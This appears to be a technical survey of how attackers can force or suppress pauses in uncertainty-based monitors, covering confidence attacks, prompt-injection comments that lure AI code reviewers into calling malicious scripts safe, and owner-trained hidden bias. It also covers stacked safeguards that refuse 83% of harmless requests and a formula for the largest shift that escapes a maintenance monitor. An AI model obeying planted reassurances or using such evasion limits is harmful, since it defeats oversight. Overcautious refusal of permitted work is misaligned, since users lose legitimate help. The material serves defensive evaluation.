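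In one example, researchers showed a picture of a chimpanzee to a classifier whose ten categories don't include chimpanzees. They proved that no change of up to 0.01 in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise the highest class probability to 22.7%. With ten categories, the highest probability is always at least 10%. A system that paused whenever the highest probability was below 50% would therefore pause on this picture, whatever changes an attacker made within the 0.01 limit.

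Some unfamiliar pictures resemble familiar ones too closely for a guarantee that the model's confidence will stay low around them. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to enforce low confidence around all unfamiliar pictures, the model also lost confidence on many ordinary ones, which in a deployed system would mean more needless pauses. They therefore enforced the limit during training only on a chosen share of the unfamiliar pictures, those easiest to separate from familiar ones. A developer has to calculate the limit for each new picture and can't assume it will be low. The proof also covers only attempts to make unfamiliar pictures look familiar, and doesn't limit how far an attacker can lower the model's confidence in a familiar one.

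### Why adding a detector is no shortcut

Classifiers that answer correctly on altered inputs are hard to build. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that building a detector for the alterations instead avoids much less of this difficulty than it seems to.

Suppose that a detector is robust up to a distance ε. For a familiar input x, this means that it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct answer or rejects the input. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects such inputs and is robust up to ε/2:

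1. Give the detector an input that someone has moved by at most ε/2 from x. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of the altered input for any input that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search must succeed, because the original x is within the search distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector correctly classifies every input it accepts within ε of x. The new classifier is therefore correct.

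The search would take far too long to run, but developers can use the proof to check whether a claim is plausible. A detector that is 90% robust to changes of 8/255 implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% on the same image collection. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Other researchers had already broken many of the 12.

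The theorem concerns altered versions of familiar inputs, so it leaves open how well a detector can tell mailboxes from stop signs. Its definition of robustness also counts every rejection of an altered input as a success, so a detector could meet that definition perfectly and still let an attacker force a pause on any input.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

An attacker can make a trigger useless without changing any answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made classifiers less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. Every predicted label stayed the same, so an operator monitoring accuracy would have seen nothing unusual.

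The attack was tried on SelectiveNet, a type of model that learns to answer a chosen share of cases and decline the rest. One version accepted 77.8% of images and was wrong on 0.67% of those. Under attack, the error among accepted images rose to 8.29%, although no colour value had changed by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. These accepted mistakes made up 6.45% of all images (8.29% of 77.8%). The model was wrong on 6.46% of all images, so it accepted nearly every image it got wrong.

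The attacker needs to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest relying on another accurate model's answers instead, or ignoring whether the answers are right. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval.

The standard defence against altered inputs is adversarial training, which trains a model to classify such inputs correctly. Researchers disagree about whether this also protects the model's uncertainty score. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a model trained this way and found no significant protection. Ledda and colleagues argue that it does protect the score, because these models are less confident to begin with and an attacker can move their uncertainty over a narrower range.

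The two groups may both be right, because Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can move the score of a single input, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether wrong answers still score as more uncertain than right ones. If training also brings the unattacked scores closer together, an attacker who can move each score less can still swap their order. A developer who uses a fixed threshold needs both measurements.

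### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) compared six earlier kinds of adversarial training under the same conditions. It measured accuracy and the AUGRC, which is the share of inputs that a model gets wrong but still accepts, averaged over all acceptance thresholds, so lower is better. Accuracy and AUGRC often did not improve together. One recent method had higher accuracy than the original form of adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%, averaged over unaltered and attacked images) but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85).

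Their own method, evidential adversarial training, changes what the network produces. Instead of probabilities, it gives an amount of evidence e_k for each category, from which the system calculates

α_k = e_k + 1, S = the sum of all α_k, p_k = α_k / S

If three categories have evidence of 17, 0 and 0, their α values are 18, 1 and 1, and their probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%. With no evidence, each category has a probability of one third. The uncertainty score is the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is lowest when one category has all the probability and highest when all the probabilities are equal. The score is about 0.39 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

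During training, a program searches for the change to each image that most distorts the logarithms of the α values, and the model learns to keep those logarithms stable. Training only against attacks that change the label could miss attacks that shift the confidence but leave the label the same.

Compared with the earlier method that had the best balance, the new method raised average accuracy from 70.29% to 71.84% and lowered AUGRC from 7.68 to 6.52. Both gains are modest, but the method improved both measures at once, with four ways of preparing the training images and three runs of each. Accuracy on attacked images was still low, however. With the most basic image preparation, the new method correctly classified 88.16% of unaltered images but only 55.38% of attacked ones, so the uncertainty score has to catch mistakes on nearly half of attacked images.

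Keeping errors low under attack can require a lot of pausing. In one comparison, a model using any of three earlier methods could answer only 18% to 26% of images if its error was to stay at 5% under attack. The system would have to pause on at least 74% of images, which would suit an attacker who wanted to stop it. The new method substantially raised the share that a model could answer, but partly by making attacked images score as more uncertain, which causes more pauses on them.

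Sournac and colleagues also derive a simple condition for when an attack cannot change a decision. In terms of the attacker's reach r for an input x, it is

|τ − s(x)| > r

If an attacker can move an input's score by at most r, they can push it across the threshold only when the score starts within r of the threshold. Better training makes r smaller, but inputs close to the threshold remain vulnerable.

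The main benchmark uses small photographs from known categories that are unaltered, attacked within a fixed limit or degraded by effects such as noise. It doesn't test whether an attacker can disguise an unfamiliar object. The evaluation uses standard attacks that search for wrong answers. An adaptive attacker would search for wrong answers with low uncertainty, and the published gains may be smaller against that kind of attack.

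### Confidence that a language model states in words

Developers often can't see the internal probabilities of a commercial language model. They can ask it to add a confidence to its answer, such as 80%, and have the system pause when this number is too low. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can change the stated number. Written with C for the stated confidence, the attack looks for a reworded question x′ that

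minimises C(x′), subject to x′ staying close in meaning to x

The attack limits how much the input's meaning can change, rather than how much its pixels can change. The attacker needs only the model's replies, because the confidence stated in them shows whether a change has helped.

Obadinma and Zhu tested attacks on general, medical and legal questions. Even substituting synonyms or adding common typing errors could lower the model's stated confidence, and the attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%. The attacks also often changed the answer, and in the worst case every answer that had been correct became wrong. Most of the defences they tried either didn't help or made things worse.

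They also attacked the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. An attacker who can add words there can lower the model's confidence in its answers to many later questions from ordinary users.

All of these attacks lowered the models' confidence, so they are evidence about whether an attacker can force a system to pause. They don't show how easily an attacker could make a model sound sure of a wrong answer. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, and newer models may behave differently.

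### Malicious code that claims to be harmless

In March 2026, security researchers at Cloudflare (2026), a company that runs websites and small programs on its network, found scripts disguised with thousands of lines of comments telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so the attacker could add them without changing what the scripts did.

Cloudflare measured how reassuring comments affect detection, using 100 scripts it already knew to be malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and tools for hiding internet traffic. The researchers added different amounts of these comments in five languages and had seven language models judge the results, in 18,400 calls. In the worst condition, detection across all models fell to 53%. The most easily misled model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%.

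This attacker doesn't need access to the model or any calculations about its score. The only real constraint is that the script must still work. No limit like the one on pixel changes applies here, and a test that allowed only small edits would have missed the attack.

An earlier trial with short excerpts had suggested that the tactic mostly backfired, because the models treated the claims as suspicious. The danger became clear only when the researchers tested whole files, as a production scanner would receive them, with comments scattered throughout. Detection rates were also only 12% to 18% for the largest files, with or without such comments. Some files were too long for a model to read at once, and in others the models missed a few malicious lines among large amounts of ordinary code. If a model could read only part of a file, the scanner should treat that file as unchecked.

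Some models became more suspicious when there were a great many comments, and one then flagged 91% of the scripts. Those flags were correct, since every script in the test was malicious or abusive. Finding out whether an attacker can use such comments to force a pause would require testing harmless scripts with the same comments.

### Uncertainty that the owner trains in

A model's owner can change its confidence score directly, while outsiders have to work through the inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) tests this with a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The targeted group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of the data. During further training, the model learned to give the correct answer for this group with only about 60% confidence.

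Accuracy barely changed, going from 91.71% to 91.78%. Within the targeted group, the model was still right about 94% of the time. If the lender sent every case below, say, 70% confidence to a lengthy review, most of these applicants would face delays or extra demands, and auditors who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

The proposed remedy is to check calibration, or whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. About 60% of answers given with 60% confidence should be right, so a group with 60% confidence and 94% accuracy stands out. In the confidence range that the owner had targeted, the gap was about 11 percentage points, smaller than the group's own gap because that range also contained genuinely uncertain cases. The owner can hide the manipulation better by lowering confidence less, but this makes it harder to exclude the group without excluding other people.

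An owner might also show the auditor different scores from those the system uses. To prevent this, the method uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets the owner prove a calculation is correct without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan case. For a larger model that judges faces, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per picture, or about 93 hours for 1,000 pictures.

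The audit works only if its reference data include enough people from the targeted group. A random sample of 1,000 loan applicants would include only about 22 of them. An auditor who didn't suspect discrimination against this combination of age, credit score and loan purpose would have no reason to look for more. Poor calibration also has innocent causes, so a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent.

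### A test at the deployed threshold

A developer can use the same procedure for pictures, text and code, though the attack itself will differ:

1. Fix the complete system as it will run, including the threshold τ. Don't adjust τ after seeing the attacks.
2. Collect ordinary inputs that should pass, along with unfamiliar and dangerous ones that should cause a pause. Include unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones. Measure how often the system pauses on each kind when nobody is attacking it.
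3. Write down what the attacker can change. For a camera, this may be a range of pixel values, and for a script, anything that leaves its function intact. Repeat the test with a looser limit.
4. Give the attacker full knowledge of the score and τ. Try to push the ordinary inputs above τ and the others down to τ or below. Use several attacks and count an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.
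5. Report both success rates at τ, next to the rates without an attack. Also report the error among accepted inputs and the attacker's reach for each input.

The fourth step requires several attacks because the obvious one isn't always the strongest. Galil and El-Yaniv raised SelectiveNet's error among accepted images to 7.72% by attacking its selection score, and to 8.29% by attacking the ordinary class probabilities, which the system didn't use to decide what to accept.

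Reporting results at τ matters because common summary figures average over thresholds that nobody will use. An operator can't tell from Fort's 71.84% how many altered pictures would get through on a given day. Galil and El-Yaniv's figures are more useful to an operator, but they keep the share of accepted images constant. A deployed system keeps τ constant, so an attack can also change how many inputs it accepts. If every score rose by the same amount, Galil and El-Yaniv's measure would stay the same, but the deployed system would pause far more often.

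Even a low success rate can be too high when attackers alter dangerous inputs to look familiar. If 1% of the altered inputs get through and an attacker can keep sending new ones, the attacker needs about 100 attempts on average to succeed. The developer should therefore state how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices.

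## Setting the threshold when inputs may be hostile

A test at the deployed threshold covers only one value of τ. To choose that value, a developer needs to know how τ affects both kinds of attack. A model with invented numbers is enough to show the pattern.

Suppose that the scores of ordinary situations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dangerous situations have the same spread around a mean of 3. The attacker's reach is 1, so an attacker can raise or lower any score by up to 1. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

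clean pause rate = 1 − Φ(τ)

pause rate when an attacker raises every ordinary score = 1 − Φ(τ − 1)

missed dangers without an attack = Φ(τ − 3)

missed dangers when an attacker lowers every dangerous score = Φ(τ − 2)

| Threshold τ | Clean pause rate | Pause rate under attack | Pauses added (points) | Missed dangers, no attack | Missed dangers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |
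| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34.1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38.3 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 34.1 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 13.6 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 2, the system pauses on 2.3% of ordinary situations. An attacker can raise that to 15.9%, and can raise the share of dangers the system misses from 15.9% to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces missed dangers under attack to 15.9%, but the attacker can then make the system pause on half of all ordinary situations.

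These figures are worst cases, in which the attacker alters every situation. If an attacker can alter only one ordinary situation in ten, the overall pause rate at a threshold of 2 is 2.3% plus a tenth of 13.6 points, or about 3.6%.

### Which pauses an attacker can add

A situation with score s causes a pause without any help if s > τ. An attacker with reach r can raise the score to s + r, which causes a pause if s > τ − r. The attack therefore makes a difference only to situations between these two limits:

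added pauses = share of ordinary situations with τ − r < s ≤ τ

This is the condition that Sournac and colleagues derived for a single input, applied to everything the system handles. It doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. A developer who has logged 10,000 ordinary scores and measured the attacker's reach can count the scores that the attacker could push over the threshold. In the example, these would be the roughly 1,360 scores between 1 and 2. If the reach differs from input to input, the developer checks each score using the reach for that input. Counting the dangerous situations with τ < s ≤ τ + r gives the added misses.

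With a reach of 1, the attacker can add pauses in a strip of the bell curve one unit wide, just below the threshold. This strip contains the most situations when it is centred on the mean, from −0.5 to 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5, and the attack adds 38.3 percentage points to the pause rate. Lower thresholds leave the attacker fewer situations to disturb, because the system already pauses on so many without an attack (84.1% at a threshold of −1).

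Making a trigger more sensitive therefore increases its exposure only until the threshold falls to a certain point, here 0.5. Most systems in service probably have thresholds above that point, since few operators would accept pauses on 31% of clean inputs. An instruction to put caution first, like the one in Xiao's tests, moves such a system towards peak exposure. Lowering the threshold past the peak doesn't solve the problem, because the total number of pauses keeps rising.

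An attack multiplies the normal number of pauses by about 17 at a threshold of 3, about 7 at 2, and about 3 at 1. An operator who hires just enough reviewers for the pause rate without attacks therefore faces the steepest relative surge with the least sensitive trigger, even though the absolute number of pauses is small.

### Moving the threshold or cutting the reach

Cutting the attacker's reach reduces both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. If the reach in the example falls from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold stays at 2, then under attack the pause rate drops from 15.9% to 6.7% and the rate of missed dangers drops from 50% to 30.9%. The rates without an attack don't change.

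The developer can also use this gain only to reduce missed dangers. With a reach of 0.5 and a threshold of 1.5, the pause rate under attack returns to 15.9%, but missed dangers under attack also fall to 15.9%. However, the clean pause rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7%.

An attacker with a reach of r who works in both directions raises ordinary scores by r standard deviations and lowers dangerous scores by the same amount. The gap between the two averages shrinks from 3 standard deviations to 3 − 2r. It falls to 1 when r is 1 and disappears when r is 1.5, at which point the two groups coincide and no threshold does better than chance.

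A large reach also distorts the choice of threshold. Let K be the cost of needless pauses relative to misses:

K = (share of ordinary situations × cost of a needless pause) / (share of dangerous situations × cost of a miss)

The threshold with the lowest expected cost, if the attacker can alter everything, is

τ = 1.5 + ln K / (3 − 2r)

Suppose that one situation in 100 is dangerous and a miss is as bad as 20 needless pauses. The best threshold is about 2.0 without an attacker and about 3.1 against an attacker with a reach of 1, who then gets 86% of dangerous situations past the trigger. If a miss is instead as bad as 1,000 needless pauses, an attacker with the same reach lowers the best threshold from about 0.7 to about −0.8, where the system pauses on 79% of ordinary situations even when nobody is attacking it. In both cases, even the best threshold leaves the trigger close to useless,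 so the developer would do better to reduce the attacker's reach.

Closing a free-text field, checking a warning against official records and training a model on altered inputs can all reduce the reach. After training, the developer has to compare the reach with the distance between ordinary and dangerous scores. If training halves the reach, that distance and the spread of the scores, every percentage in the example stays the same.

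### Several triggers joined by "or"

Developers often install several triggers and have the system pause if any one of them fires. An attacker then needs to set off only one trigger to cause a pause, but has to keep every trigger from firing to avoid one.

The next table compares one trigger from the example with two, assuming that their scores are independent and the attacker can move both by 1. The last column shows a single trigger with its threshold lowered until it pauses about as often as the pair.

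| | One trigger, τ = 2 | Two triggers, τ = 2 each | One trigger, τ = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pause rate | 2.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Pause rate under attack | 15.9% | 29.2% | 24.2% |
| Missed dangers, no attack | 15.9% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| Missed dangers under attack | 50.0% | 25.0% | 38.2% |

At the same clean pause rate, the pair misses fewer dangers than the more sensitive single trigger, but it lets an attacker force more pauses. With seven such triggers, an attacker could make the system pause on 70% of ordinary situations. If the system pauses only when both triggers of a pair agree, the pause rate under attack falls to 2.5%, but the attacker gets 75% of dangers through.

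Some triggers in a real system are usually easier for an attacker to set off than others, and the easiest one determines how hard it is to force a pause. If a developer adds a filter that pauses the system when certain words appear in a document, anyone who can write in the document can stop the system by including those words, however robust the other triggers are.

The gain in missed dangers depends on the triggers failing on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of inputs that get past two safeguards at once:

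p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of hostile inputs that get past each safeguard alone, and ρ is the correlation between the safeguards' failures. If each safeguard misses 50%, the pair misses 25% when ρ is 0 and 37.5% when ρ is 0.5, so the correlation halves the benefit of adding the second safeguard. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found little gain from pairing monitors in practice. When each monitor was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair flagged 1.8% of them. When a pair could flag no more than 1% in total, none did better than the best single monitor.

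Alotaibi and Ahmed also put seven safeguards around small, older language models and measured how often the combined system refused harmless requests. Four of the safeguards had adjustable thresholds, and they set each one to block 1% of an outside collection of 805 general instructions. If those four had behaved the same way on new text, together they would have blocked at most 4% of it. The other three, which included a guard model and a system prompt that encourages refusal, had no adjustable threshold.

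Combining the results of safeguards measured one at a time gave a false refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled stack refused 83% of harmless requests. Safeguards in a stack run one after another, and some change the prompt that the next one receives, so separate measurements don't show how the whole stack will behave. The 1% setting also failed to carry over from one collection of harmless text to another. A developer therefore has to measure the clean pause rate on the complete system, with the kind of requests it will receive. An attacker could raise the 83% rate by at most 17 points, but only because the stack already refuses most harmless requests.

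### A proof that robustness costs performance

Lowering the threshold enlarges the set of inputs on which the system pauses. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that any such enlargement has a price. Their classifier chooses between two categories, with a fixed boundary between them, and abstains in some region of the possible inputs. They define two errors:

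nominal error = share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on

adversarial error = share of altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong without abstaining

Extending the abstain region by a patch raises the nominal error if the patch contains unaltered inputs that the system used to answer correctly, because abstaining on them counts as an error. Unaltered inputs that it used to answer wrongly already counted, so the nominal error cannot fall. The extension also lowers the adversarial error if the patch contains altered inputs that the system used to answer wrongly, because these no longer count towards it.

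The proof doesn't depend on where the patch lies, how the developer chose it or what method the attacker uses, so in that sense the trade-off holds for any abstention rule. But the proof compares an abstain region with a larger one that contains it, and doesn't compare regions in different places. In the paper's one-dimensional example, a well-placed region gives a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary one at the same nominal error. The proof also keeps the classifier's boundary fixed. The paper leaves open whether adjusting the boundary and the region together could improve the trade-off, so the theorem doesn't establish a limit on better classifiers.

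Al Makdah and colleagues also varied the threshold on four classifiers of handwritten digits, which abstained when their highest class probability was too low. For one of them, raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.95 expanded the abstain region from nothing to a tenth of the input space, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 expanded the region to the whole space. For the classifier whose output changed most gradually with its input, the region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose. If the scores of ordinary inputs are bunched as tightly as the first classifier's, and the threshold is just beyond the bunch, a small change in score is enough to move most of those inputs across it. Developers can find such bunches by plotting their logged scores before they choose a threshold.

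The adversarial error does not count abstentions on altered inputs. Al Makdah and colleagues reason that a classifier that abstains has avoided the attack because it has not given a wrong answer. By this measure, a classifier that always abstains is perfectly robust, and the nominal error keeps developers from building one. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 would count as a gain in robustness because missed dangers under attack fall from 50% to 15.9%. Neither error would include the rise in the pause rate under attack from 15.9% to 50%.

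### Guarantees that leave forced pauses out

Some of the strongest guarantees in learning theory use the same accounting. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow the attacker to replace test inputs with anything at all, without any limit on the size of the change:

1. The learner trains a classifier on n labelled ordinary examples.
2. A random draw produces n more ordinary examples, the true test set.
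3. The attacker, who knows the classifier and the algorithm, changes as many of these as they like.
4. The learner examines the altered test set, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer.

In the last step, the learner searches for alternative classifiers that agree with its own on the training examples but disagree with it on many of the test inputs it still accepts. It abstains wherever they disagree, and stops when it finds no more such alternatives. The method assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates. If the learner's classifier were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the correct rule would be another such alternative, and the search would have continued.

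With high probability, the learner's errors on the altered test set and its abstentions on the true test set are each at most about

√((2d / n) · log₂ 2n)

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidate rules are. It is the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible combination. For d = 10 and 100,000 examples, the limit is about 6%.

The limit on abstentions applies to the test set as it was before the attacker changed it. For the inputs that the system actually receives, Goldwasser and colleagues give

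abstentions on the altered set ≤ abstentions on the true set + share of inputs altered

If the attacker alters 40% of the inputs, the guarantee allows the system to pause on 46%. The paper counts a rejection as "false" only if the attacker left the input alone. This is reasonable because when an attacker can send anything, some inputs will have no reliable answer, and the system should reject them. The guarantee also protects bystanders, because an attacker who fills part of the test set with strange inputs can't make the system pause on many untouched ones.

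Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study inputs that arrive one at a time. Before each round, the attacker decides whether to inject an input or let a random draw supply an ordinary one. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label. Its total error is

error = wrong answers on all inputs + abstentions on ordinary inputs

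The learner isn't penalized for abstaining on an injected input. Goel and colleagues explain that otherwise its error would grow in proportion to the number of injections, and the attacker can inject as many as they like. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), which corrects some of the original arguments, explains that abstaining on ordinary inputs has to be penalized because the learner could otherwise avoid every mistake by never answering. Heinzler also points out that the learner never finds out which inputs the attacker injected, so it can't calculate its own error. An operator looking at a log of pauses may have the same problem.

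Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, sharpened these guarantees. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over T rounds and for any positive β,

wrong answers ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

expected abstentions on ordinary inputs ≤ 2T / β

The number β works like a threshold. With d = 10 and a million rounds, setting β to a million limits the learner to about 480 wrong answers and an average of two needless abstentions. Setting it to 1,000 halves the limit on wrong answers to about 240 but raises the limit on needless abstentions to an average of 2,000. These limits are low for a system under unlimited attack, but if 400,000 of the million inputs came from the attacker, the learner could abstain on all of them and still satisfy both.

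When the learner doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs, the limits are much weaker. Against an attacker who plans every injection in advance, it can keep wrong answers to the order of T^α and needless abstentions to the order of d·T^(1−α), where the developer chooses α between 0 and 1. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this for some classes of rules, so reducing one kind of error there must increase the other.

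Whether it makes sense to let a system abstain without penalty depends on who needs the answer. Blanchard and colleagues give an example where it does. A processor can predict which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait until the condition is known. If it waits on an injected input, it is no slower than a processor that never predicts. Similarly, nobody loses much when a filter doesn't classify a picture that a spammer made up.

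The assumption fails when the attacker tampers with a case that belongs to someone else. The false notice in an approved report is an altered input, and the pause harms the person waiting for the report. The assumption also fails when each pause uses something scarce, such as a reviewer's time, because even worthless inputs then delay real ones. Goel and colleagues motivate their model with medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where abstaining hands the decision to a doctor or a driver, whose work the error formula doesn't count.

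### Charging for forced pauses

An alternative is to put a price on every abstention. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller fixed amount c for any abstention, whoever supplied the input. Their learner's average cost is, with high probability, at most about

c · (share of inputs altered) + (2d / n) · log₂ 2n

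With c = 0.1, 40% of inputs altered, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the first term is 0.04 and the second about 0.0035, so nearly all of the guaranteed loss now comes from the altered inputs. The formula includes forced pauses in that loss but doesn't prevent them. The total is about what the learner would lose if it were given a list of the altered inputs and abstained on exactly those.

A single penalty for pausing makes no distinction between a barely altered input and an unrecognisable one. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue that a system should be able to answer when the change is tiny, so the penalty for pausing should be higher there. They tested CCAT, an existing method for training classifiers to reject attacks. On handwritten digits, the CCAT classifier rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and did well on the usual measures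 of robustness. Yet for 99.30% of the images, they found a change of at most 0.02 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that made it reject.

In one of Chen and colleagues' penalty schemes, the penalty for rejecting an input that someone has changed by an amount r is 1 − r/ε, where ε is the largest change under consideration. With ε = 0.4, the penalty is 0.95 after a change of 0.02, almost as much as for a wrong answer, and 0.25 after a change of 0.3. The researchers then trained classifiers to keep the total penalty for wrong answers and rejections low. On a standard set of small photographs, their method reduced this total by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

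They also describe a simple way to limit both attacks at once. For example, a classifier might give the right answer for every change to an input up to a distance of 6, and pause whenever the input lies within 2 of the boundary between categories. A change of less than 4 leaves the input more than 2 from the boundary, so the system answers correctly without pausing. A change of up to 8 can move the input at most 2 past the boundary, where the system pauses instead of giving a wrong answer.

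If the classifier is reliable up to a distance m and pauses within b of the boundary, an attacker needs a change of about m − b to force a pause and about m + b to cause a wrong answer. Widening that band by increasing b, like lowering a threshold, makes wrong answers harder to cause but pauses easier to force. Making the classifier reliable over a greater distance makes both attacks harder.

It is hard to know how far an input is from the boundary. Lorenz and colleagues note that proving exactly whether a change within a given distance can alter a neural network's answer is NP-complete, so in practice exact methods work only for small networks. Certifiers for larger networks use approximations that never certify a vulnerable answer as safe but fail to certify some safe ones. A system that relies on them will therefore pause on some inputs far from the boundary, and an attacker can force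 a pause with a smaller change than m − b suggests.

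## A worked case: a maintenance agent that checks its readings against physics

The evaluation of *ConfGuard*, the maintenance monitor mentioned earlier, measures both kinds of attack on the same trigger and gives a price for every pause. The monitor uses a rule about how machines wear out instead of a learned novelty score, so one can calculate how far an attacker can go unnoticed.

The monitor protects an agent that looks after engines. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, describe the appeal of such agents. Traditional tools handle narrow tasks, such as monitoring equipment or scheduling its maintenance, and an agent might handle the whole job. In ConfGuard's version, a decision goes through three steps:

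1. A neural network reads the last 30 cycles of sensor data and estimates how many cycles of life the engine has left, up to a cap of 125.
2. The monitor compares the estimate with the engine's history. If it pauses, the case goes to a human maintenance planner.
3. Otherwise, a language model looks up the procedure in a collection of manuals and orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action.

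The main tests used simulated jet engines from a public NASA collection. The data include 21 sensor measurements, and the records run until failure for the training engines but stop before failure for the test engines (*DODEM*, 2023). The simplest set has 100 test engines, which gave 10,196 windows of 30 cycles each.

### Two kinds of wrong order

Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, showed that an attacker can mislead such a network at any time by adding one fixed pattern of small changes to the sensor data. The attacker computes the pattern once and doesn't need to keep reading the data. They changed no reading by more than 1% of its range. They tried to make estimates too high, because an operator who believes an engine has plenty of life left may postpone maintenance until it fails. For one network, the share of estimates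 at least 10% too high rose from 28% to 87%. A pattern computed on a different network raised it to 85%.

An attacker can also push a healthy engine's estimate down so that the agent orders unnecessary immediate maintenance. *ConfGuard* calls this a false alarm, which is confusing because the monitor raises no alarm. Both this attack and hiding a failing engine depend on false familiarity.

### A rule about wear

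The simplest check is whether an estimate is physically possible. ConfGuard puts a margin of about 28 cycles on either side of each estimate, wide enough to contain the true value at least 90% of the time on clean data. An estimate of 70 becomes a range from 42 to 98. Remaining life can't be negative, so the monitor could score each estimate by how far the lower end of its range falls below zero. But an attacker who raises a failing engine's estimate also raises the lower end, which reduces the score.

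The monitor therefore also uses the engine's own past. An engine with 80 cycles left has 79 left after the next cycle. Its remaining life never rises and never falls by more than one cycle per cycle. The monitor takes the last k estimates it accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles since then, and finds the median. This median is the anchor, the value the engine should have reached by now. There are two versions, A↓ and A↑, because an engine near the cap may stay at 125 for a while without anything being wrong. A↑ leaves such high estimates unreduced. For a new estimate f, the score is

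s = the largest of (28 − f), (A↓ − f), (f − A↑) and 0

The first term grows when the lower end of the range drops below zero, the second when the estimate has fallen too fast, and the third when it has risen. Rejected estimates stay out of the history, so an attack that the monitor detects can't move the anchor.

The rule applies to an engine's actual remaining life, counted back from the moment it fails. Estimates are noisier, so the threshold has to allow for their ordinary errors. A repair raises the remaining life, so an operator would presumably have to clear the history afterward.

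### One engine with numbers

Suppose the monitor has accepted three estimates of an engine's remaining life: 95 cycles, made 15 cycles ago; 84 cycles, made 5 cycles ago; and 82 cycles, made 1 cycle ago. (The tested version keeps up to 30 estimates.) Subtracting the cycles that have passed since each estimate gives 80, 79 and 81, so both anchors are 80. The new estimate is 78. The terms of the score are −50, 2, −2 and 0, which gives a score of 2.

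With a history of 30 estimates, the monitor tolerates a disagreement of about 20 cycles with the anchor, a value that follows from the paper's calculation of how quickly an attacker can drift. The estimate of 78 passes, and its range is 50 to 106. The system's decision rule calls for immediate maintenance if the lower end is below 25, no action if it is above 60, and an inspection in between. This engine gets an inspection. (The rule printed in the paper compares the upper end with 25, but the reported attack results fit only the lower end.)

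Now suppose an attacker adds a pattern like the one Basak and colleagues designed. *ConfGuard* fitted its own version, which happened to lower estimates, by 65 cycles on average. The estimate drops from 78 to 13, and the lower end of its range drops to −15, which calls for immediate maintenance. The first term of the score, the check against zero, is only 15, below its threshold of about 24, so it would not have caused a pause on its own. The second term is 80 − 13 = 67, far above its threshold of 20, so the monitor pauses.

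An attacker who knows the threshold would stop sooner. The monitor accepts any estimate from 60 to 100, and at 60 the lower end of the range is 32, so the engine still gets an inspection. The general limit uses the operating slack, the distance between the clean estimate and the point where the score starts to rise:

downward slack = the smaller of (f − 28) and (f − A↓)

upward slack = A↑ − f

largest undetected shift in one step = slack + threshold

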